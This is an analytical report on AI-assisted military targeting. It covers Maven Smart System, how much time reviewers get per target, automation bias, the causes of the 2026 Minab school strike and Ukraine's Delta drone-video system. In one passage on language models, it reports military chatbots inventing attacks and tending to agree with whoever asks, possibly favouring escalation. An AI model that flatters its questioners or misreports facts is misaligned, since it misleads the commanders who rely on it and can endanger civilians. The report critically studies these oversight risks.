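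Most detections never become targets. NGA was receiving millions a day in 2025, while US forces in Iran struck a few hundred targets a day. The rest are mostly trucks and ships that nobody wants to attack, but they also include whatever users chose not to display. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that planners can choose which datasets they see and even write their own display tools. They have to be selective because nobody could read 179 feeds at once. If a planner hides the data that shows a clinic next to a target, the map presumably won't show the clinic.

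The people developing the system told Manson that people acted at six points in their decision cycle. She told Hendrix that with Maven, computers were taking over at three of those points, and at one a person was only supervising. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, so the balance may have changed since. A commander still made the decision to strike. According to Kraus, General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it began helping Ukraine, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

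Manson points out that Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than officials' frequent promise that there will always be a human in the loop. A commander who approves a list of fifty targets at once might satisfy that wording, though it is unclear whether this counts as a human decision about each target.

### Ukraine and the Scarlet Dragon exercises

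The 18th Airborne Corps first used the system at scale after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. At first the detectors had trouble with snow, and the map often took eight seconds to respond because the data was crossing the Atlantic as many as four times. By May the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", each with a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans avoided the word "target" so that they would not appear to be fighting the war themselves, and the Ukrainians decided what to hit.

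On some days the corps passed on 70 points of interest, and on its busiest day it passed on 267, or one every five and a half minutes. Kraus reports these figures from Manson's book. They count the suggestions the Americans sent, so they don't show how many were correct or how many the Ukrainians attacked.

Manson told Fresh Air that in one case the Ukrainians hit a target 18 minutes after the Americans found it. She also described occasions when Ukrainian information showed only a truck, but the Americans asked the Ukrainians to trust them and hit what was in fact a mobile missile launcher. The Americans had better data and had earned some trust by then. Still, the Ukrainians set aside their own assessment when it disagreed with the Americans', which is when a second opinion is most useful.

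The best-known measure of the system's efficiency comes from the exercises. Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 staff, matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 and is widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history. CSIS presents the comparison as the most striking public evidence of Maven's productivity but does not independently confirm it.

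Probasco's team interviewed people from the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Most of these people had helped to build or run the system. Exercises end with shots at practice targets, so a wrong approval harms nobody and may never be noticed. The 20 people in the room also don't include those whose work has moved elsewhere, such as the image labellers and the staff of at least 21 companies that supplied software. Counting them would make the hundredfold saving in staff much smaller. Even a tenfold saving would be remarkable, though, and people kept asking for the system.

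They asked for Maven despite some complaints. In 2023 a senior commander who used it gave it a C-plus, Manson told Fresh Air. It had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, according to CSIS, and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had over 100,000, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many of these users have no role in choosing targets. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reports that the Pentagon is extending the system to logistics, supply chains and budgets.

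On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a programme of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. This status gives the system a permanent place in the budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and a related system for managing battles.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, Pentagon officials told reporters that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (The Washington Times, 2026). CSIS says Maven helped with the strikes and calls their number a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed.

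The tenfold figure seems too high if it refers to bombing. Fresh Air described the same 1,000 targets as nearly double the scale of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war, which implies that American forces struck about 500 without Maven. CSIS may mean the number of targets that a given staff can prepare, since it also cites an anonymous NGA official who credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed. Preparing more targets would not necessarily lead to more strikes.

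The military also didn't find all those targets that day. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against that set of targets. Maven could have helped refine the list, match weapons to it and track the results. But an air force with a finished list can bomb a thousand places without object-recognition software, and Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total need not be due to AI. People had far longer than a day to check the list, but that didn't guarantee that anyone would, and it still included a school in Minab.

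Targets that move or turn up during a war are a better test, because somebody has to find and check them quickly. Manson said on a podcast with Bateman that many of the later targets in Iran would have been of this kind. Central Command has not published a breakdown.

CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the 38th day, an average of about 342 a day, or about 324 without the first day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later said that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which credits it with a part in essentially every American strike. "Helped" could mean that the software found the target or only that somebody looked up the target's location on the map.

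### What language models add

In late 2024 Palantir began connecting the system to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude worked on the text and data around the images and did not detect objects in them. Manson told Fresh Air that Claude could help with everything short of approving a target.

An officer can type a question in ordinary words instead of searching menus and databases. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can ask the system to list radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Language models can also suggest a weapon, draft a plan or look for patterns across thousands of detections. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process.

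Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that with language models, the number of targets the system could process rose from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. The anonymous NGA official in her book also described a fivefold increase in targeting speed, so these are probably the same claim. Nobody has published the test behind it or explained what "process" includes. The forces in Iran struck an average of about 7 percent of 5,000 targets a day, which suggests that aircraft, munitions or the supply of worthwhile targets limited the bombing more than the software did.

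Sean Batir, then Maven's chief technology officer, told SpaceNews that one way to meet commanders' demand for information was "trying to compress the information", and that he was getting very positive results from language models. Summarizing differs from detection because it replaces the sources with new sentences. A detector filters out a lot of video but leaves the frames it flags whole, so an analyst can see that a supposed missile launcher is a bus.

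Suppose 200 reports of 300 words each arrive overnight, and a model condenses them into a 150-word summary, 0.25% of their total length. One report says that a building was "possibly" a headquarters, and another says that families had moved in last week. If the summary calls the building a headquarters and omits the families, the officer reading it can't tell that anything is wrong. In Uruzgan, people made similar changes by hand when they reported two children as one adolescent. To check for such errors, the officer would have to read all 60,000 words, which takes about four hours at a normal reading speed. Links to sources make it easy to check what the summary includes, but they don't show that it left out the families.

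Manson told Fresh Air that military users had complained of chatbots that invented attacks. Advisers to the military had warned her that the models tended to agree with whoever asked the question and could favour escalation. Someone who asks whether striking now is a good idea may therefore get a yes partly because of the wording. NGA staff told her that hidden checks run before the answer appears, including one in which the model plays an attacker and challenges its own reasoning. She had not seen them work, and in May 2026 GZERO Media reported that the military still lacked sufficient fixes.

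The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic, which refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks. The new models may make these errors more or less often, but checking a summary will take just as much work.

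### How many minutes a reviewer has

The number of people who review targets for Central Command is not public, so any figure for review time has to start from an assumption. Take 20 reviewers, the size of the cell in the exercises, and suppose that all 20 posts are filled around the clock. Together they have

20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes a day.

Dividing by the number of targets gives the time available for each:

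| Targets a day | Where the rate comes from | Minutes each, with one reviewer | Minutes each, if two people check separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 | Busiest day for Ukraine | 108 | 54 |
| 342 | Average in Iran | 84 | 42 |
| 1,000 | First day in Iran, or capacity before language models | 29 | 14 |
| 5,000 | Reported capacity with language models | Under 6 | Under 3 |

These are upper limits because they assume that targets arrive evenly and that reviewers take no breaks and have no other work. The time has to cover target vetting, in which intelligence staff check that the information behind a proposed target is accurate, as well as working out who else is nearby and which weapon to use. Reviewers also spend time on the targets they reject. If they considered ten candidates for each of the 342 targets struck per day in Iran, they had about eight minutes per candidate.

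The lawyer who assessed the Uruzgan convoy needed well under half an hour, and he had colleagues beside him who had read the messages. At 1,000 targets a day, a reviewer could make a similar assessment of each one. At 5,000, a reviewer would have time to look at an image and perhaps one other source. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each of 20 people would have 72 seconds per decision.

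More reviewers would solve much of this. Giving each of 5,000 targets a day a full hour would take 208 people on duty at any moment, or 625 working eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for leave and illness. They would need training and the authority to reject targets. That is many more people than a cell of 20, but under 1 percent of Maven's users, so the Pentagon could probably find them. Adding them would, however, give up much of the staff saving that makes the system attractive.

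### Whether faster approval means less checking

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people can validate the AI's labels inside the same program. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

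The best support for this view is Cukor's recollection that analysts once spent nearly all their time gathering data. By his figures, an analyst who spent 100 minutes on a target would spend 97 gathering data and 3 analysing it. If the software cut the gathering to 7 minutes, the whole job would take 10, and the analyst would still have 3 minutes for analysis. The work could therefore be ten times as fast with no loss of rigour.

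A further fivefold gain would cut the job to 2 minutes, which is less than the original analysis took. Once there is no more gathering time to save, any further reduction has to come from the analysis, so either people analyse less or the language model does part of it. A unit can also raise its daily capacity by adding staff.

According to GZERO Media's summary of Manson's view, the ability to verify or cross-check is "quietly eroding", even though commanders still make the final call. Her main example is an Army artillery officer who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea of why the software had flagged them.

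This is one man's account of one step in the process, and accepting a detection does not authorise a strike. His approvals may also have been reasonable, since a tank in an open field takes a second to recognise and an officer who has just seen forty correct boxes has some grounds for trusting the next one. However, he could not see why the software had chosen each item, which is worrying. He could confirm a tank by looking at it, but a building flagged because of intercepted calls looks like any other building, so his click would only give the appearance of a second opinion. People at later steps may then treat the item as already checked by a human.

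Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Cooper's assurance doesn't address this risk, since a person who clicks "accept" every few seconds is still making the final decision. CSIS shows that the software lets people check, but not that they do. Neither side has published how many errors reviewers catch. Manson's evidence is thin, but it at least describes what a reviewer did.

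The military may already have better evidence. Supporters told Manson that these systems tag every piece of data so that investigators can trace a decision from start to finish. The same records should show how long each box was on the screen before somebody accepted it, and how often anyone clicked "reject". The military has said it cannot tell whether particular airstrikes used AI, but somebody could find out if the tags are as complete as supporters say.

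## Why the Minab school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during morning lessons. The United States is the only country in that war known to operate Tomahawks, and a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, a March legal analysis from Just Security. Official US target records still listed the building as part of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base next door, although it had been a school for about ten years and an American analyst had noticed the change in 2019.

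### The strike and the number of dead

Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound while between 170 and 264 pupils were there. After the first hit, the principal moved children into a prayer room and called their parents to come and get them. The second missile hit that room. It is unclear whether anyone looked at the result of the first strike before the other missiles landed.

The death toll depends on who is counting:

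- Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.
- Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Shalev gives the same total from independent investigators, who counted 123 children among the dead.
- A UN fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them in another city, Lamerd, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That leaves 156 for Minab. (The United States denies the Lamerd strike.)
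- Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, in the Associated Press version. In Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN report from July, the same media's figure is 168 children and 14 adults.

The death toll is probably close to 156 or 157, because the more detailed counts nearly agree, though they may share local sources. The figure of 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children, so somebody has probably confused the two. If 168 counts only the children, the total comes to 182, which may be the source of the "about 180" in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

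### A record that nobody corrected

The American military had several chances to learn that the building was a school:

| When | What there was to notice | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A new fence cut the building off from the base, the watchtowers went, and three public entrances opened | Satellite images |
| By 2017 | Playground markings | Satellite images |
| For years before the strike | Dozens of photographs of the pupils | The school's web pages |
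| 2019 | An analyst's note that the site had changed | An intelligence tool with no link to the target database |
| Early 2026 | Warnings that data on Iranian targets was old | The software for preparing targets |

The first three rows combine details from Just Security and the news digest Newser. The analyst's note comes from a Los Angeles Times investigation, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises.

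The official target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The analyst had written the note in a different tool, so it could reach a target planner only if somebody copied it into MIDB. People reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody made the correction. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

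The DIA is supposed to be replacing MIDB with the more automated Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the move is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Just Security also cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when planners reportedly used an outdated map.

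Most accounts also blame old imagery. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that it was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence, entrances and playground markings were all there by then, so a picture from that year should have shown a school unless the angle or resolution hid the details. If the date is right, the picture's age explains little. More likely, the label predated the conversion and nobody examined the picture closely enough to question it.

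### The warnings and the optional check

Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) turned the DIA's data into coordinates for the strike. Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings were part of the software for preparing targets and prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources are anonymous, and their account shifts blame from the agency that kept the records to the commanders who used them, so it should be treated with some caution until documents confirm it.

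The warning was probably a poor guide to which target was wrong, so commanders might understandably dismiss it, but it was a very good reason to check the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has 1,000 targets, of which ten are no longer military. If most of the data is old, the warning might appear on all ten and on 792 of the other 990. Only 1.2 percent of the targets with a warning would then be wrong. A commander who dismissed any one of these warnings would almost certainly be right, but dismissing all 802 would mean approving strikes on ten civilian sites.

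US doctrine includes a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it is optional. The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but that it remains unclear whether it asked for vetting. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

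Vetting would not necessarily have saved the school, however. If the staff had looked the building up in MIDB, they would have found it listed as a naval facility and confirmed the target. Just Security notes that a legal review using the DIA's old classification would not have exposed the mistake either. Somebody would have had to check a recent image or a source outside the database.

### Human error or the software

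In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that outdated data may have caused the mistake. Investigators were also examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs had played a part, as Futurism recounts, but officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. They called the strike a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime", as quoted by the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. According to a Semafor report from the same month, summarised by Newser, AI was unlikely to have played a part because the building was on a long-maintained list of fixed sites, and current AI tools are less involved with those than with moving targets.

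By September the explanation had changed. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the still unreleased inquiry, reported that investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Erfan (2026) relays these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that exaggerates them. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

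"Recommended" could mean that Maven's detectors examined a picture of the school and wrongly identified a military building, or that the software took an existing entry from the target database, ranked it and showed it to a planner. The second seems much more likely, because the building had been part of the base before Maven existed and was still in the records under its old description. If so, both explanations can be true, because people let the record go out of date and the software then passed the error on.

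Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI sped the faulty intelligence into decisions and left fewer opportunities to verify it, though it may not have created the error. Just Security had raised the possibility in March that software "laundered" the old label by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. This is plausible because a planner who opens a paper file from 2012 can see its age, whereas an entry on a current map, with a priority and a suggested weapon beside it, looks as if somebody has recently examined it. But there is no public evidence yet of what the planners of this strike saw on their screens.

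The September account deserves more weight than the March one because the investigators had six more months to work. It is still anonymous, though, and "overreliance" could refer to anything from one planner's habits to a decision to cut staff because the software was supposed to replace them. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very probably correct, but that person could still have relied entirely on what the software displayed.

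The inquiry's report would help settle the matter. A general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress. On 19 May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" and acknowledged only that the strike "correlated" with an American missile. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said that month that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

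According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. The report apparently had not been released by early December. In mid-November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still assessing the strike's legality from public evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

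The secrecy also affects the military. Cohen reports that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, even though other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used it. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. By early July, it had not ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Another source told him that the two could have run at the same time.

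### How much of this was overload

The number of targets does not explain why nobody caught the error, because planning for the opening strikes had lasted months and in some cases years, which left time to check the fixed sites. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. Spending an hour checking each one against a recent picture and a public map would take 25 people one working week. Checking all 13,000 targets of the first 38 days would take them about three months, though some of the later targets were new.

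Overload better explains the state of the records. An agency that maintains a worldwide database by hand never finishes, because buildings change use without notice and most entries will never matter. But the analyst had noticed the school in 2019, and the information then stayed in a tool that planners did not use. The CIA's draft report on the Detroit bomber similarly failed to reach the people who could have used it. Better sorting of new images would not have helped, because the failure came after a person had found the relevant fact.

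The effect of the staffing cuts is harder to judge. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that before the war, Hegseth dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. Its former staff might have insisted on a check, but it is unclear whether they would have reviewed this list. The shortage of people who know how to develop targets also predates the cuts. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that the career had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

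The poor records were the main cause, since a correct entry would have kept the school off the list however hurried the planners were. Haste was the next most important, if Cohen's sources are right, because it removed the last chance to find the mistake. It was also the easiest of these causes to avoid, since the United States and Israel chose when the war began and could have taken a few more days to check.

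### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Just Security treats the rule as customary law, which binds countries even if they have not ratified the treaty. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A patrol under fire may have only seconds to decide, whereas the planners at CENTCOM had a fixed target in a place that satellites photograph regularly.

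The officers who set the coordinates presumably never saw the 2019 note, and it would be unfair to blame them for ignoring something their system did not display. But they had a duty to seek information as well as to act on it, and recent satellite images and the school's own web pages would have been enough without the note. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

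The government as a whole employed the analyst who noticed the school, and it had known for years that its databases did not connect. Just Security points out that the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians applies throughout planning, and describes the failure as systemic rather than individual. On that reading, a government is not excused because its planners didn't find correct information that it held elsewhere.

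American policy is more forgiving than the protocol in that it accepts an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. An entry in the official database is some basis for such a belief, but a much weaker one if it carries a warning that the data is years out of date. Cohen's report, if accurate, therefore weakens this defence.

It is harder to say whether the strike was a war crime. In March, Just Security concluded that a mistake caused by outdated data fell well short of the intent and knowledge that the International Criminal Court's statute requires. It also considered commanders unlikely to be liable unless someone had specifically warned them that the building was misclassified. The warnings Cohen describes do not quite meet that test because they were about the age of the data, not the presence of a school.

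The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The disagreement is mostly over whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Just Security suggests that a more realistic charge would be dereliction of duty, which requires only negligence under American military law, but prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular service member.

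The host of the blog Lawfire, introducing Boothby's guest post *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), also asks why Iran would put a school beside a base. That is a fair question for the Iranian authorities, but it would matter more to the American case if a missile aimed at the base had damaged the school by accident.

### Whether another AI check would have caught the error

CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Some targeting experts also told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Whether such a check would have saved the school depends on which data it used:

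| What the check does | What it would have found in Minab | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the official target record again | A naval facility | No |
| Checks the age of the record | Old data | Yes, but planners reportedly had such warnings already |
| Compares the 2019 picture with a new one | A school in both | Probably not |
| Classifies the building in a new picture | A sports field, painted walls and no watchtowers | Possibly |
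| Searches other intelligence tools | The analyst's note | Yes, if the tools are connected |
| Looks up public maps and websites | A school | Yes |

Change detection software, in the third row, could even do harm. It would correctly report that the site looked the same as it had seven years earlier, and a planner might take this as confirmation that the site was still a naval building.

A second check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose ten targets on a list are civilian, and each of two checks misses 30 percent of such errors. If the checks use independent sources, together they will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, or about one target. If both use the same database, they will miss the same three, and the second check may make the commander more confident without catching any more errors.

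Public maps contain errors, many real bases have a school or clinic nearby, and an enemy who knew about the check could label a barracks as a school. Planners would therefore have to investigate the alerts rather than delete every target that produced one. That would still be manageable. If the check flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, ten analysts could each investigate one a day and finish in a working week.

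An alert would also need to be hard to dismiss, because one that a hurried commander can close with a click may do no more good than the earlier warnings did. CENTCOM could require a named analyst to record what a recent picture shows before anyone can approve a strike on a fixed site. In Minab, the picture would have shown a playground, and the analyst would have had to explain why it belonged to a naval base.

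## How Ukraine's Delta system handles drone video

Delta consists of a digital map, on which Ukraine's armed forces share what their drones, sensors and soldiers find, and the programs that supply the map with data. Crews, analysts and commanders open the same record of a tank or a trench, so a correction reaches everyone with access to it. The analyst's note about the Minab school had no such route to the people planning strikes. Many units share the work of checking what Delta's software detects, whereas the American corps that developed Maven's targeting process used a single cell of about 20 people.

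### From a volunteers' map to the whole military

A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka made the first version of Delta. The group began using drones to gather intelligence around the time of the Revolution of Dignity, the protests that brought down Ukraine's president in 2014. In 2016 some members joined the armed forces and developed Delta in their own unit, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, dates the early system to 2015. At first Delta was only a map that showed soldiers in eastern Ukraine where the enemy was.

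The government approved Delta for the defence forces in February 2023, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt of Ukraine decides to introduce Delta system in Defense Forces* reported. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, the Ministry of Defence took over its development that year, and the whole defence sector, including the police and border guards, officially adopted it in August 2024. A year later the defence minister ordered its use at every level of the armed forces and called it "the only source for all data exchange", Janes reported.

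Soldiers open Delta's map on a phone, tablet or computer and choose layers, such as trenches or jamming stations. Centres in eight cities along the front combine reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units. The data is stored on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, and front-line users access it mostly through Starlink satellite internet. According to Panfilovych's *The government decided to introduce the Delta system*, only users at the highest level see everything, while others see only certain layers.

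CSIS reported that military personnel were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month to Delta's map in late 2024. By mid-2026 troops were adding more than 8 million objects a month, or about three a second, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). The later figure may include objects other than enemy ones, so the true increase could be well below thirteenfold. Delta was also carrying more than 75,000 video streams a day. In early 2026, its module for managing drone missions replaced two paper reporting forms.

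The number of Delta users is less clear. In late 2024 the developers were aiming for 100,000 users. Scroll.media reported more than 150,000 simultaneous views of drone video in 2025, but one person can have many streams open.

### One video stream, from the drone to a strike

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, describes the process in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. With details from other accounts, it runs roughly like this:

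1. **Streaming.** The drone crew shares its live video through Vezha ("tower"). A Territorial Defence battalion built the program for its own use, and the ministry then developed it into a module of Delta, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*.
2. **Choosing feeds.** An operator picks the streams that matter to the unit, by location and by crew. The operator in Andreasen's example has thirty on the screen.
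3. **Detection.** Avengers, the ministry's object detection software, runs over the connected video and puts an alert beside a feed when it finds a probable vehicle.
4. **Confirmation.** A person looks at the picture and classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car" or "howitzer", and as friendly, enemy or unknown.
5. **Marker.** That person publishes the object to a layer of the map, with its coordinates, the time, an image, the source and the reporter's user name.
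6. **Assignment.** A module called Target Hub lets units build target lists and assign strikes on the map, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025). A local commander who already has authority to fire can act at once.

*Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes screens in an underground command post where coloured frames mark Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and anything hard to tell apart in orange. When a red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line, a duty officer logged his coordinates.

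Choosing which feeds to watch already excludes most of the video, since thirty streams are a tiny share of the day's 75,000. One person cannot watch even thirty closely, since sixteen were too many for the observers in the prison television tests. The operator therefore depends heavily on the alerts. By Andreasen's account, Avengers searches mainly for vehicles and equipment, so a man on foot may well go unnoticed.

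The later steps compare well with Uruzgan, where the captain never saw a picture, because a Ukrainian strike crew can open the image behind a marker and message whoever took it. Pilots can also use their judgment during the strike. Software can hold a drone on its target for the last seconds of flight, but Andreasen found that experienced pilots often preferred to steer by hand, because they hit more often that way and could tell when the software had locked on to the wrong thing.

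### Detections, markers and hits

Ukrainian officials publish large figures about Delta's handling of drone video, and press reports tend to conflate them. The best known comes from the Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, from September 2024. Despite the title, the figure counts detections by the software, and the ministry did not say how many of them people had confirmed.

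| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 12,000 a week | Pieces of equipment that Avengers detected | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| 2024 | Over 4,000 a day | "Intelligence targets" that troops identified and categorised with Vezha | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| Late 2024 | Over 600,000 a month | Enemy objects that personnel put on the map | CSIS |
| August 2025 | Over 2,000 a day | Targets destroyed with Delta's help | Janes |
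| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million a month | New objects on the map | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| June 2026 | 200,218 in the month | Drone hits that officials confirmed | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |

If three drones filmed the same tank, it can appear in several rows, and perhaps more than once in the first. The June figure is the only one in the table the ministry describes as confirmed, and it covers soldiers, shelters and enemy drones as well as vehicles. That monthly count had risen steadily from 105,798 in January, which implies roughly 900,000 hits in six months, yet the ministry gives only 820,000 reports of results for the whole past year. Presumably one of these numbers excludes something that the other includes.

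Avengers identifies 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video and takes 2.2 seconds for each, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* (2025). UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* still quoted these numbers in October 2026. The 70 percent figure measures recall. If it had applied in September 2024, and all 12,000 weekly detections had been correct, the software would have missed about 5,000 more pieces of equipment each week. The ministry gave no figure for precision, the share of detections that are correct, so outsiders can't tell how many false alerts an operator has to dismiss.

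### Camouflage, decoys and jamming

Ihor Matviyuk runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones. According to Air Force Times, he said in March 2026 that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. He thought it would work well in a large offensive, when vehicles have to leave cover. This is one person's account without test data, but Matviyuk has no obvious reason to understate what such software can do.

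Matviyuk's figure need not contradict the ministry's. The ministry counts equipment in the video, and presumably a person had to recognise a vehicle there before it could count as a miss. Matviyuk seems to count all targets, including those under nets. If both figures described the same software, which they probably don't, at most about 71 percent of targets would have been recognisable in the video, since 0.7 × 0.71 is about half.

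Because so many drones fly over the front, a single miss matters less. If one crew overlooks a howitzer, another may fly over it an hour later. But repeated passes help much less against good camouflage. Suppose that on each pass the software has a 70 percent chance of detecting each of 60 vehicles in the open and a 5 percent chance of detecting each of 40 under nets. One pass would find about 44 of the 100 vehicles. Five passes would find about 69, including nearly all of those in the open but only nine of those under nets. If every vehicle had the same 44 percent chance on each pass, five passes would find about 94. A commander who assumes that repeated passes have found everything will therefore be wrong mainly about the camouflaged vehicles.

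Decoys can make the software report targets that aren't real. Suppose it finds 30 of 100 real vehicles under nets and 45 of 50 dummies parked in the open. Dummies then make up 60 percent of the 75 vehicles on its list, even though it has labelled each one as a person glancing at the frame might have. CSIS states that Avengers can tell decoys from real targets, but gives no success rate. A reviewer with time can look for other signs, such as engine heat or fresh tracks. Because Delta never deletes data, the reviewer can also check past records for a tank that hasn't moved for three weeks and so may be a decoy.

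The harm a false alarm does depends on where it happens. Along parts of the front, almost all the residents who could leave have left, so an alert on an empty tree line wastes a few seconds of an operator's time or, at worst, a cheap drone. It makes sense to accept many such alerts in order to miss fewer guns. False alarms can still be dangerous there, because some residents stay and the two armies use similar equipment. The orange frames are for cases where a false alarm could kill Ukrainian soldiers.

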